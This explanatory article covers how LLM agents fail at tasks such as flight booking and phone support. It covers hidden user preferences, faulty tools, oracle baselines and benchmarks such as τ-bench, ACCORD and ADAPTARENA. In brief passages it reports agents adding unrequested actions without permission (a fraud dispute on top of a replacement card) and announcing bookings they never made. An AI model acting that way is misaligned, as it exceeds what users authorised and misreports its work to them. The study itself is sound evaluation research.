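# How tool unreliability and uncertainty about user preferences limit LLM agents

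## How does an agent act for a user, and where can it go wrong?

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out tasks for a person through software. It can search for flights, charge a card or move a meeting, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. The agent does this through *tools*, which are functions that its developers have connected to the model. The model calls a tool by writing out the tool's name and some arguments. Developers now build such agents for shopping, travel booking, customer service and programming.

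An agent can fail at a task because it lacks a fact about the user, such as a dislike of layovers, or because a tool breaks or returns false information. If it fails even though it has the facts and the tools work, the failure is an *execution error*. Researchers try to tell these causes apart because their fixes have little in common. For example, an agent may need to ask the user about layovers because even a perfect search service has no record of that preference, but asking doesn't help when the search service is broken.

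### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a one-way flight from New York to San Francisco on 15 December for less than $400. The user dislikes layovers but has not said so. The agent has a search tool and a booking tool, but the search tool sometimes times out, which means it does not respond within the time allowed.

The model starts from a block of text that holds the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. It produces either a tool call or a message to the user. Ordinary software around the model, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text, produces another step, and so on. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) traces this template to ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model writes a little reasoning before each action. The paper describes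 the process as a language model iterating over a growing log. During the run, that log is the agent's only information about this user and this trip.

In a good run, the agent asks about layovers, learns that the user wants none, searches, retries when the search times out, finds a nonstop flight for $310, books it and stops. It can go wrong at six points.

An agent can first go wrong in **learning the user's preference**. A one-stop flight at $240 meets the request as stated, so an agent that never asks about other preferences will probably book it.

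An agent that has information about the user's preferences can still fail, because it must also **select the relevant preference**. For example, a profile built from past conversations may record that the user dislikes layovers, likes aisle seats, eats no meat and wants a washing machine in the hotel. An agent that filters flights by seat but overlooks layovers has failed to use a preference it had on record.

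**Planning** goes wrong when the steps are individually sensible but come in the wrong order or break a rule. *τ-bench* (also spelled tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents, includes a shop whose exchange tool works only once per order. A user wanted to exchange two items, but the agent, built on GPT-4o, exchanged one first, which made the second exchange impossible.

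**Calling the tool** can fail if the agent enters a wrong date or an invented flight number. Such errors were once very common. In the same tests, an agent built on GPT-3.5 made about two calls per retail task with identifiers that did not exist, while one built on GPT-4o made roughly one such call every two tasks.

The agent then **reads the result**. After the time-out, it may wrongly tell the user that no flights leave on 15 December. That false conclusion is the agent's error, even though the tool failed first. Some classifications merge the two kinds of failure. *MemGen* (2025), for example, uses *tool response error* both for a tool that returns wrong content and for an agent that misreads correct content. That category has to be split to tell whether the tool or the model needs fixing.

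The last point is **deciding to stop**, where *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes two errors, premature termination and termination miss. In the first, the agent stops too early, for example by announcing a booking when it has only run a search. In the second, it continues when it should have stopped, for example by reserving a hotel that nobody asked for. *𝜏-knowledge*, a 2026 extension of τ-bench by Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, found the second error in many models. They did what the task required and then added extras without permission, such as a fraud dispute on top of a replacement card.

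### The same situation as a decision process

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, models the agent's situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In such a process, an agent acts step by step in a world it sees only in part, and the world's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action.

The state consists of the environment, which includes seats, fares and existing bookings, and the conversation so far. At each step, the agent either acts on the environment through a tool or sends the user a message. A tool action returns an observation and may change the environment. A message brings back a reply that depends on the user's goal and preferences, which the agent cannot observe.

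In symbols, write eₜ for the environment at step t, cₜ for the conversation, g for the user's goal and P for the set of preferences. The state is

sₜ = (eₜ, cₜ).

The agent π picks an action aₜ on the basis of its history hₜ₋₁ and the latest observation oₜ:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where "~" means "is a random draw from" and the bar means "given". If the action is a tool call, the environment E produces a new state and a new observation:

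eₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ ~ E(· | eₜ, aₜ).

If the action is a message mₜ, the next observation is the reply of the user U:

oₜ₊₁ ~ U(· | g, P, cₜ, mₜ).

P does not appear in the state or in the line for tool calls. The agent learns about P only from what the user writes, in the opening request or in later replies. A real agent may also have a tool that reads past bookings, in which case the environment holds traces of P that a tool call can find. Yao and colleagues include the user's private instructions in the state, but the agent still cannot see them.

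A time-out is a tool-call failure. When a fare search times out, the fares still exist, but the agent learns almost nothing about them. A time-out from the booking tool is worse, because the reservation may or may not exist and a careless retry could buy a second ticket. If the search tool returns yesterday's fare with no warning, the agent's observation is false.

An unstated preference and a faulty tool both leave the agent short of information, the first about P and the second about eₜ. More searches won't reveal that the user dislikes layovers, and asking the user won't recover the list of fares, though a frequent traveller might remember a nonstop flight. A time-out is easier to notice because it leaves an error in the log, whereas the agent has to suspect an unstated preference without any such sign. A stale fare also leaves no error, but the agent can correct it with another tool call.

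A tool failure can also keep an agent from learning what a user wants. *ACCORD* includes users who realise they want checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. If the search tool is down, the agent can't show them that fare, so they never realise they want it.

### Simulated users and the place of τ-bench

To test any of this, researchers need a user who withholds some information. Most tests of tool use before τ-bench (2024) had no such user. Yao and colleagues say earlier benchmarks gave the agent all the information upfront. In *ToolSandbox*, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of two widely used benchmarks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and ToolEval, whose requests were self-contained and unambiguous.

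The likely reason is convenience. A complete instruction usually determines the right answer in advance, so a program can check the agent's result. When an instruction is incomplete, someone has to answer the agent's questions, and hired people are slow, expensive and answer differently each time. Researchers on dialogue systems had long used simulated users, but those relied on hand-written rules or symbolic specifications.

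The assumption that tools work probably comes from the same wish for repeatable tests, though papers seldom state it. τ-bench kept this assumption. Its tools are deterministic Python functions, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result, and a call returns an error only if it breaks a rule, such as by naming a payment method that is not on file. ToolSandbox was an early partial exception. Its messaging tool raises a connection error while the phone's cellular service is off, and the agent has to turn the service on and try again.

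τ-bench changed the user to a *user simulator*, a second language model (at first GPT-4) that plays the customer from a written instruction with an identity, a request and some preferences. The simulator has access to its conversation with the agent but not to the tool calls, and it ends the run when it determines that the matter is closed. The agent gets a set of tools and a policy document, but not the customer's instruction. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, which gave the user tools too, and τ³-bench in March 2026, which added voice calls and a large knowledge base.

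Later simulators follow stricter scripts. In *ACCORD*, the simulator reveals an ordinary unstated preference only when the agent asks about it directly, and it does not volunteer several at once. Another model call checks each reply against the script and can send it back to be rewritten up to five times. Lu and colleagues found that a simulator given only a goal tended to invent facts, so they added sample dialogues and a statement of what the user does and does not know. Simulators still make mistakes, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them "unreliable proxies for human users" in its title.

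### Scoring a run

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

τ-bench scores outcomes. It multiplies two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts that the user needed. This is fast and leaves no room for a judge's taste, but Yao and colleagues concede that a full mark doesn't prove good conduct, since an agent might process a return without the confirmation that the policy demands. The method also breaks down if a task has more than one acceptable ending or a wrong answer key. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks for reasons of this kind.

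*ACCORD* gives partial credit. For an outcome ω and n preferences p₁ to pₙ,

outcome score = [1 if ω meets the goal, otherwise 0] × (r(ω, p₁) + … + r(ω, pₙ)) / n,

where r runs from 0 (preference unmet) to 1 (fully met). A stricter measure, *perfect outcome*, is 1 only if every preference gets full marks. Say the traveller has four preferences: no layover, a fare below $400, arrival before evening and a checked bag. If only the $310 nonstop meets all of them, the measures come out as follows.

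| How the run ends | Database correct | Share of preferences met | All preferences met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop flight, $310 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One-stop flight, $240, other three preferences met | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Step limit reached, nothing booked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the traveller only mildly minds layovers, the scorer can give the unmet preference a score of, say, 0.4, which raises the second run's score to (3 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.85. The choice of measure greatly affects the headline result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.81 on *ACCORD*'s travel tasks but met every preference in only 21% of them.

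All these measures describe a single run, and agents vary from run to run. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. From n attempts with c successes, the estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of c. If the agent books the right flight in three runs out of four, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6, pass^3 is 1/4 and pass^4 is 0. The older measure *pass@k* asks for at least one success in k attempts, and here it already reaches 1 at k = 2. That is fine for a programmer who can discard the bad drafts, but a traveller can't discard a ticket so easily.

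How far pass^k falls as k rises also helps show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks or solves tasks inconsistently. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 50%. If it instead had a 50% chance of solving each task, its pass^4 would be about 6%. In the original retail tests, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% and a pass^8 just under 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Much of the failure therefore came from particular tasks that GPT-4o repeatedly got wrong, though inconsistency also contributed.

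Newer models have since scored higher. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 87% on the English airline tasks and 81% on retail, counting empty and malformed outputs as failures. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes some models as nearly saturating τ²-bench. Scores are still low on harder tasks. On the banking tasks that Sierra added in 2026, GPT-5.5 led the company's leaderboard with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%.

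### From a failed run to its cause

These numbers don't show why a run failed, and the test itself may be at fault. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that bugs can stop an agent from solving a task, so it reads transcripts alongside pass rates.

Reading transcripts is laborious, and the causes found depend on the reader's categories. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, annotated 170 failed runs, marking the first error from which the agent did not recover. In 39 failed τ-bench retail runs with GPT-4o, they attributed a third of the failures to missing information about what the user wanted. Misread tool output and departures from the plan or policy each accounted for 21%. Only one run failed because of a system fault, which is unsurprising in a test whose tools are built to work. System faults accounted for 14% of 42 failed runs of Flash, an agent that diagnoses incidents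 in live cloud services.

Yao and colleagues had sorted 36 failures of the same model on the same set of retail tasks. They attributed 55% to wrong arguments or wrong information given to the user, 25% to wrong decisions and 19% to requests that the agent only partly resolved. Their scheme has no category for missing information about the user. The runs differed, but the difference in labels could explain much of the disagreement. For example, if an agent orders the wrong lamp because it never asked about the power source, the failure is a wrong argument under one scheme and missing information under the other. A more direct check is to change one condition, by writing the preference into the request or repairing the faulty tool, and run the task again to see whether the agent succeeds.

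## What does an oracle baseline measure?

An *oracle baseline* is a test condition in which the tester gives the agent information it would normally have to find out. For the traveller who dislikes layovers, the tester adds "direct flights only" to the request and leaves the flights, the tools and the scorer unchanged. The tester then compares the result with the *hidden-preference condition*, in which the agent must ask about layovers or infer the dislike from other information. Since only the added phrase differs between the two conditions, any consistent difference in scores comes from stating the preference.

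### Reading the gap

Write S(known) for the agent's average score when it has the preferences and S(hidden) for its average when it does not. Then

cost of not knowing = S(known) − S(hidden),

everything else = 1 − S(known).

Suppose an agent books the right flight in 80% of tasks when it knows the user's preferences and in 50% when it doesn't. Not knowing the preferences lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points. The agent still fails in 20% of tasks when it knows them.

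The 20 points include broken tools and mistakes in the test itself, as well as execution errors. Princeton HAL found mistakes in the original τ-bench airline tasks that can make an agent fail even if it knows everything about the user. Some answer keys include cancelling flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, and some tasks have dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible.

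The agent can usually still ask about a hidden preference, so the 30-point gap measures the loss that remains after its questions. An agent that always asks about layovers and remembers the answer would have a gap near zero, even though the preference was essential to the task. To measure what the preference itself is worth, the tester needs a further condition in which the preference is hidden and the agent can't ask. If our agent scored 35% there, the preference would be worth 45 points, of which the agent's questions recovered 15.

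Averages also don't show which tasks changed. For example, out of 100 tasks, an agent might solve 45 in both conditions, 35 only when it knows the preferences, 5 only when it doesn't, and 15 in neither. That gives the same 80% and 50%. The five tasks it failed only when it had more information could be bad luck, since agents vary from run to run, or the extra text could have confused the agent. Repeating each run several times helps distinguish these explanations. Chance also affects the overall gap. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the gap's standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points but could easily explain a gap of 5.

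### Profiles, single preferences and plans

Testers use the word "oracle" for quite different amounts of help. A tester can give the agent the user's whole profile, which leaves the agent to select the entries that matter for this flight. If the tester supplies only "no layovers", the agent can skip that selection. If the tester supplies a complete plan, such as to search for nonstop flights on 15 December, choose one below $400 and book it, the agent only has to carry it out.

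These oracles can be used together. If an agent does better with the single preference than with the profile, the difference estimates how much performance it loses by having to select the relevant preference itself. If it does better still with the plan, the further gain estimates how much it loses by having to plan. An "oracle score" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the agent received.

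*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help in this way, although its agents were missing evidence rather than user preferences. The benchmark has 405 investigations of natural disasters. In each, the agent receives a package of files about an event, typically 34, and has to decide which ones answer the question. *EarthVerse* gave the agent one kind of hint at a time, never including the answer, and measured the change from a baseline score of 66.4 out of 100. The score gives equal weight to the answer and to how the agent reached it.

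| Hint | Change in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which files are relevant | +14.7 | +5.5 to +24.7 |
| What role each piece of evidence plays | +11.3 | +2.3 to +21.3 |
| Which kinds of tool are useful | +2.2 | −3.6 to +7.3 |
| A high-level plan | −0.5 | −7.1 to +4.4 |

The agent apparently had a reasonable idea of how to investigate but had more trouble finding the right records. The intervals are wide, so a plan might still help a little or do some harm. This plan was also only an outline, with much less detail than a list of the exact tool calls. Even with the relevant files identified, the score reached only 81.1.

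More information is not always better either. GPT-5.5 scored 29.4 when Cui and colleagues gave it the evidence as one long block of text, with no extra reasoning, and 51.3 when it had to retrieve the evidence itself. The comparison is confounded because the runs with the block of text also involved no tool use, so the model had no chance to calculate or check anything. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with whole-profile oracles, since a long profile can contain the relevant preference without making the agent any better at using it.

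### Two causes at once

So far only the information has varied. To study faulty tools as well, a tester can run the same tasks in four conditions. The scores below are invented.

| | Tools reliable | Tools faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences known | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Preferences hidden | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Hiding the preferences lowers the agent's score by 0.30 when the tools work, and faulty tools lower it by 0.20 when the agent knows the preferences. An agent with both problems scores 0.20, which is 0.10 below the score it would have if the two losses added up (0.80 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.30). This additional loss, which appears only when both problems are present, is the *interaction*.

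Faulty tools and hidden preferences could together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. A broken search tool can keep a preference hidden, as with the checked luggage in *ACCORD*. A limit on the number of steps could also add to the loss, because an agent that spends its steps on retries has fewer left for questions. But if hidden preferences and faulty tools make the same tasks fail, the combined loss will be smaller than the sum, because each failed task is counted only once.

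The size of the interaction depends on the score one would expect without it. Hidden preferences leave the agent with 0.50/0.80 = 62.5% of its successes, and faulty tools leave it with 75%. If the two problems struck independently, the agent would keep 62.5% of 75% of its successes, for a score of 0.80 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.375. The additional loss would then be 0.175, rather than the 0.10 found by subtracting both losses from 0.80 to get an expected score of 0.30. Both calculations are legitimate, but because they use different expected scores, they can disagree about the direction of the interaction. A score of 0.35 would be worse than expected under the first and better than expected under the second.

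Suppose a developer starts in the worst condition, at 0.20, and fixes both problems. The total gain is 0.60, but how much of it is attributed to each fix depends on which comes first.

| Order of repair | Gain from supplying preferences | Gain from repairing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences first | 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60) | 0.20 (from 0.60 to 0.80) |
| Tools first | 0.30 (from 0.50 to 0.80) | 0.30 (from 0.20 to 0.50) |
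| Average of the two orders | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Whichever repair comes first also gets credit for the 0.10 of interaction, so averaging over the orders splits it equally. This average is the *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. It is a fair way to divide blame in a report, but the number of conditions it requires doubles with each added cause, from eight for three causes to 1,024 for ten.

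A developer who can make only one fix can compare what each would add to the current score, instead of using the average. Supplying the preferences raises a score of 0.20 by 0.40, while repairing the tools raises it by 0.30, so the preferences should come first. An oracle baseline run only with reliable tools would have shown a gain of just 0.30 from the preferences, which underestimates their value for a product whose tools keep breaking.

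Interactions are also harder to measure than simple gaps, because they combine the chance errors of four scores. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the standard error of the interaction in this example is about 0.09, nearly as large as the interaction itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes about 900 runs per condition. Using the same tasks in all four conditions usually helps, because a hard task then lowers the score in every condition.

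### The τ²-bench ablation

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes parts of a set-up to see how much each one matters. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes one that removes either the user or most of the planning. Its tasks are telephone-support calls in which a customer has no service, has no working mobile data or can't send picture messages. The agent has 13 tools for looking up and changing the customer's account. Only the customer, played by GPT-4.1, can operate the phone, using 30 other tools for actions such as switching off airplane mode or reseating the SIM card. The researchers ran each of the 114 tasks four times. A run succeeds if the phone and account end up in the right state, for example with the phone connected to the network.

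The ablation has three modes:

- **Default:** the agent talks the customer through the repair.
- **No-User:** there is no customer. The agent receives a ticket that describes the problem and says what would count as solving it, and it operates all the tools itself, including those on the phone.
- **Oracle Plan:** the customer is back, but the agent starts with the full sequence of tool calls that solves the task, including the customer's.

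OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in Default mode and 18 points more, or about 52%, in No-User mode. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42% in Default mode and 25 points more, or about 67%, in No-User mode. The 67% figure is less certain because the paper elsewhere puts o4-mini and two other models together at "around 50%" in Default mode. Both models also did better with Oracle Plan than in Default mode, and o4-mini gained more from the plan.

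The No-User scores show how often agents fail even when they don't have to talk to a user. GPT-4.1 failed almost half the tasks despite having a clear description of the problem and being able to take every action itself.

Longer tasks were harder in both modes. Service problems need about two actions on average, mobile-data problems about four and picture-message problems six. In Default mode, success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. No-User scores were higher, but the advantage shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that communication is not the only bottleneck, which seems right, but the shrinking gap doesn't show that conversation matters less in long tasks. If an agent scores almost nothing in Default mode and, say, 15% in No-User mode, the gap is only 15 points, but working through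 a customer has prevented nearly every success the agent could have had.

#### When extra guidance hurts

The researchers also varied the policy document, which contains the agent's instructions for handling support requests. The original version describes common problems and their fixes, while a second version gives a more specific workflow for each kind of problem. With the workflow, both models did slightly better in Default and No-User modes but worse in Oracle Plan mode, where they already had the correct sequence of actions. Barres and colleagues suspect that having two sets of directions confused the agent, but they did not test this explanation.

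An oracle score is not a strict upper bound on what an agent can do, because language models, unlike an ideal reasoner, can't always ignore true information they don't need. If the oracle's information both helps and distracts the agent, the gap between the oracle and hidden-preference scores will understate how much the agent loses by not having that information. A tester could check for this by adding an equally long but irrelevant passage to the hidden-preference runs.

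#### What the No-User mode leaves out

The 18 and 25 points don't measure the effect of uncertainty about the user alone, because No-User mode removes the conversation as well as the uncertainty. In a worked example from the paper, a customer called John Smith has no service because his phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. In the Default run, he checks his network status, and his phone shows both problems. He tells the agent only about airplane mode and the missing signal, so the agent needs another round of questions to discover the SIM problem. In the No-User run, the agent reads the full network status directly.

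The No-User agent also starts with the customer's name, phone number and complaint, so it doesn't have to ask for them. It never has to explain a step to a customer who does only one thing at a time. Some of the simulated customers are designed to be difficult, such as a 64-year-old retired librarian who is confused by technical terms and worries that a reboot will delete her photos.

Removing the simulated customer also removes the simulator's own mistakes. Barres and colleagues checked 50 telecom conversations and found simulator errors in eight, including three serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task. At that rate, serious errors could explain at most about 6 points of GPT-4.1's 18-point gap, though three cases are too few to pin the rate down. The choice of simulator can matter more. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom*, a third-party list of results, shows HyperCLOVA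 X 32B Think scoring 65.1% with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 92.3% with GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.1 was the agent, its score barely changed between the two simulators, from 80.9% to 81.2%. Such lists can mix results from different set-ups, so the 27-point jump is suggestive at best, but it is larger than either gap in the ablation.

In these tasks, the agent mostly lacks information about the state of the phone, and only occasionally about a preference, such as a customer's refusal to change plans. A cleaner test of missing information would give the agent the ticket at the start but leave the customer in control of the phone. The difference from Default mode would then measure how much the ticket helps, and the remaining difference from No-User mode would measure how much working through another person hurts performance.

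#### Scores in 2026

The ablation tested models from early 2025. The paper's lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is long out of date in saying that the best assistants solve 34–49% of the new tasks. On Artificial Analysis' 2026 leaderboard for the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, the top two models both score 99.1% and the third scores 98.8%. On LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3% and GPT-5.4 scores 98.9%.

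With the best agents at 99%, a No-User mode can raise their scores by at most one point, so these tasks can no longer show whether conversation hurts their performance. Conversation may still hurt it on harder tasks, such as Sierra's banking tests, where scores remain far lower.

### When the tool supplies the answer

An oracle can also replace what a tool returns. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Tools All We Need?* while studying what they call the *tool-use tax*, the accuracy a model loses by working through a tool-calling procedure. Their main tasks were 500 school-level arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences added. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and a distractor might mention that Marcus sold clips to someone else. The models could use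 a calculator.

The researchers compared the following conditions, among others. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, step-by-step reasoning | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| No tools, but a tool-calling format | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calculator that returns a placeholder | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
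| Working calculator, distractors removed | 52.5 | 79.7 | 76.0 |
| Calculator that returns the final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

All three models did best without tools, except that the Qwen models did even better when the calculator gave them the answer. For Qwen3-4B, a working calculator lowered accuracy by 33.4 points. Zhang and colleagues split this change into three steps by comparing consecutive rows, from the first to the fourth. The format lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, the tool-calling procedure lowered it by another 54.2, and real calculations raised it by 21.4.

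There is some reason to doubt the 54.2-point figure. The experiment isolated the procedure by using a calculator that returns nothing useful, which is a faulty tool, so some of the loss may come from how the models respond to a useless result rather than from calling a tool. The split also follows a single order, and another order could have divided the same 33.4 points differently.

The working calculator helped little partly because the models hardly needed it. They could solve, by reasoning alone, 90–95% of the problems that they solved with the working calculator but not with the placeholder. The penalty was much smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. There, the models with tools trailed the models without them by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

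Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the arithmetic loss with a small classifier that runs when the model tries to finish and can make it continue. On a separate set of test problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a step in which the model reviews its calculations raised it to 74.9%. Many of Qwen3-4B's failures therefore seem to come from stopping too early. The gains were much smaller for the other two models.

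#### Shares of failures and failures per task

The researchers sorted the failed runs by type. In *under-computation*, the model makes too few successful calculations. In *planning mismatch*, it carries out a coherent but wrong calculation. In *evidence drift*, it relies heavily on irrelevant sentences. In *integration failure*, the last tool result is correct but the model still answers incorrectly.

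When the calculator returned the final answer, under-computation and planning mismatch disappeared. Integration failures rose from 0.9% to 65.6% of all failures for Qwen3-4B and from 2.8% to 73.9% for Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that integration is the remaining bottleneck once the computation is reliable.

But these are shares of failures, and the total number of failures fell sharply. If an agent fails 40 times for one reason and 10 times for another, eliminating the first raises the second from 20% to 100% of failures, even though it still accounts for only 10. Multiplying each share by the overall failure rate shows whether integration failures became more common. For Qwen3-4B, the failure rate fell from 47.9% to 10.8%, which gives the following figures.

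| Type of failure | Share of failures, working calculator | Share of failures, answer supplied | Per 100 tasks, working calculator | Per 100 tasks, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-computation | 58.4% | 0% | 28.0 | 0 |
| Planning mismatch | 16.3% | 0% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Evidence drift | 23.5% | 34.1% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| Integration failure | 0.9% | 65.6% | 0.4 | 7.1 |

Integration failures did increase, from 0.4 to 7.1 per 100 tasks, and from 0.7 to 4.9 for Qwen3-32B. Shares of failures can be misleading. Evidence drift's share of Qwen3-4B's failures grew by almost half, while the number of cases fell by two thirds. The paper describes this type as left "intact" by the perfect calculator, which is true only in the sense that some cases remained.

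Integration failures increase partly because of how they are defined. A failed run counts as an integration failure only if the last tool result was correct, and this calculator's result is always correct. A model that would previously have followed a wrong plan now receives the right answer along the way, so if it still fails, the run can now count as an integration failure.

The calculator may even have caused some of the failures, because it returns the answer to the whole problem whatever the model enters. Suppose the model enters 48 ÷ 2 to find Natalia's sales in May. It should get 24, but the calculator returns 72, the total for both months. A model that treats 72 as the May figure may add the 48 clips from April and answer 120. Under the study's definition, that would count as a failure to integrate a correct result, even though the model used the number it received reasonably. Errors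 like this might explain why GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% with the answer available from the calculator and 90.7% with no tools. A fairer oracle would correct a wrong expression and return the value of the corrected one, so that each result matched the step the model was working on and the model still had to combine the steps.

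## What errors remain when the agent is told the preferences?

To satisfy an unstated preference, an agent must first **infer** it from evidence, for example by noticing that a traveller's last five flights were all nonstop. It must then **select** that preference from everything else it knows about the traveller and **apply** it by finding and booking a nonstop flight.

An agent given the user's whole profile doesn't have to infer the user's preferences, but it still has to select the ones relevant to the task. If it is given only the relevant preference, such as "no layovers", it doesn't have to select either. Any remaining failures are then failures to apply the preference, unless they come from faults in the tools or the test.

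### Five levels of access to the same preferences

*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, September 2026) compares how agents perform on the same tasks when given different amounts of information about the user. The benchmark has 480 tasks on three test websites: an online shop, a Reddit-style forum and a map service. Each of its ten invented users has twelve preferences, such as cycling, vegan food or sorting products by price, although a few are facts, such as the user's phone model. Half of the tasks depend on one unstated preference and half on two. For example, a user asks how long it takes to get from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building, and the right answer depends on whether that user drives.

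The benchmark also needs a history from which an agent could infer these preferences. Shin and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-VL-32B-Thinking, carry out 120 similar tasks with the preference written into the request, as in "I prefer driving". They kept the recordings and removed the stated preferences. They then ran six models at five levels of access:

- **No profile:** the agent has only the task.
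- **Inferred preference:** a search program picks the two recordings of this user that best match the task. A small model, GPT-5-nano, looks at the screenshots and writes a one-sentence summary of the user's preference, which the agent receives. The researchers call this set-up AdaptiveAgent.
- **Reconstructed profile:** GPT-5 writes a profile from the actions and written thoughts in all of the user's recordings. This is partly an oracle, because the model that made the recordings knew the preferences and could mention them in its thoughts.
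- **Full profile:** the agent has all of the user's true preferences.
- **Oracle:** the agent has only the preference that the task requires.

The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | No profile | Inferred preference | Reconstructed profile | Full profile | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.71 | 15.62 | 17.71 | 68.33 | 82.92 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.17 | 15.00 | 17.71 | 56.04 | 72.29 |
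| GPT-5.4 | 8.96 | 12.71 | 14.17 | 51.04 | 71.04 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 8.96 | 11.04 | 15.00 | 46.46 | 66.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.92 | 11.67 | 14.17 | 41.87 | 62.92 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7.29 | 10.42 | 15.42 | 25.21 | 40.83 |

Subtracting neighbouring levels turns these scores into losses. The gap between the inferred preference and the full profile is the inference loss, the gap between the full profile and the oracle is the selection loss, and whatever the oracle leaves unsolved is the execution loss. In percentage points:

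| Model | Inference loss | Selection loss | Execution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52.7 | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 41.0 | 16.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 35.4 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2 | 21.1 | 37.1 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 14.8 | 15.6 | 59.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro fails about 84% of tasks when it has to infer the user's preference. Inference accounts for 53 of those 84 percentage points, and only 17 remain when the model is told the preference (the oracle condition). Qwen-3-VL-32B fails about 90% of tasks with an inferred preference, and most of its failures, 59 percentage points, remain under the oracle.

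With inferred preferences, all six models score between 10% and 16%, although their oracle scores range from 41% to 83%. A model that handles websites well loses more from a bad preference summary because it would have solved more of the tasks with a good one. Qwen-3-VL-32B has a small inference loss because it would have failed many of those tasks anyway, so the small loss doesn't mean that it is good at inferring preferences.

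Every model loses between 15 and 21 points when it has to pick out the relevant preference. The loss varies more as a share of each model's oracle successes, at 18% for Gemini-3-Pro and 38% for Qwen-3-VL-32B.

Some of these selection errors come from using too many preferences. In one task, an agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but it also applied the user's preferred sorting order. The task didn't call for sorting, and the new order changed which cheese came first. In another task, an agent shopping for a USB mouse instead overlooked the user's preference for gaming products and filtered the results by a rule of its own.

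### How much of the 53 points is the agent's fault?

The agent never looks at the user's history. The search program chooses the recordings and GPT-5-nano interprets them, so the 53 points measure the whole pipeline. Part of the inference loss is therefore a selection loss, because the search program decides which recordings are relevant to the task.

For all six models, the search finds a recording of the right kind in 71.88% of tasks. GPT-5-nano then receives each recording only up to the screenshot that best matches the task. If the user sorted the products just after that screenshot, the decisive click may be missing.

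People did much better with the recordings. Two annotators from outside the project looked at 60 of them, with the stated preferences removed, and identified the preference in 85.83% of cases on average. If Gemini-3-Pro searched as it does now, interpreted the results as well as these annotators, and then did as well as it does under the oracle, it would solve roughly 0.72 × 0.86 × 0.83 = 51% of the tasks, compared with the actual 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, because this estimate treats the three steps as independent and ignores the added difficulty of tasks with two preferences, but much of the inference loss still looks avoidable.

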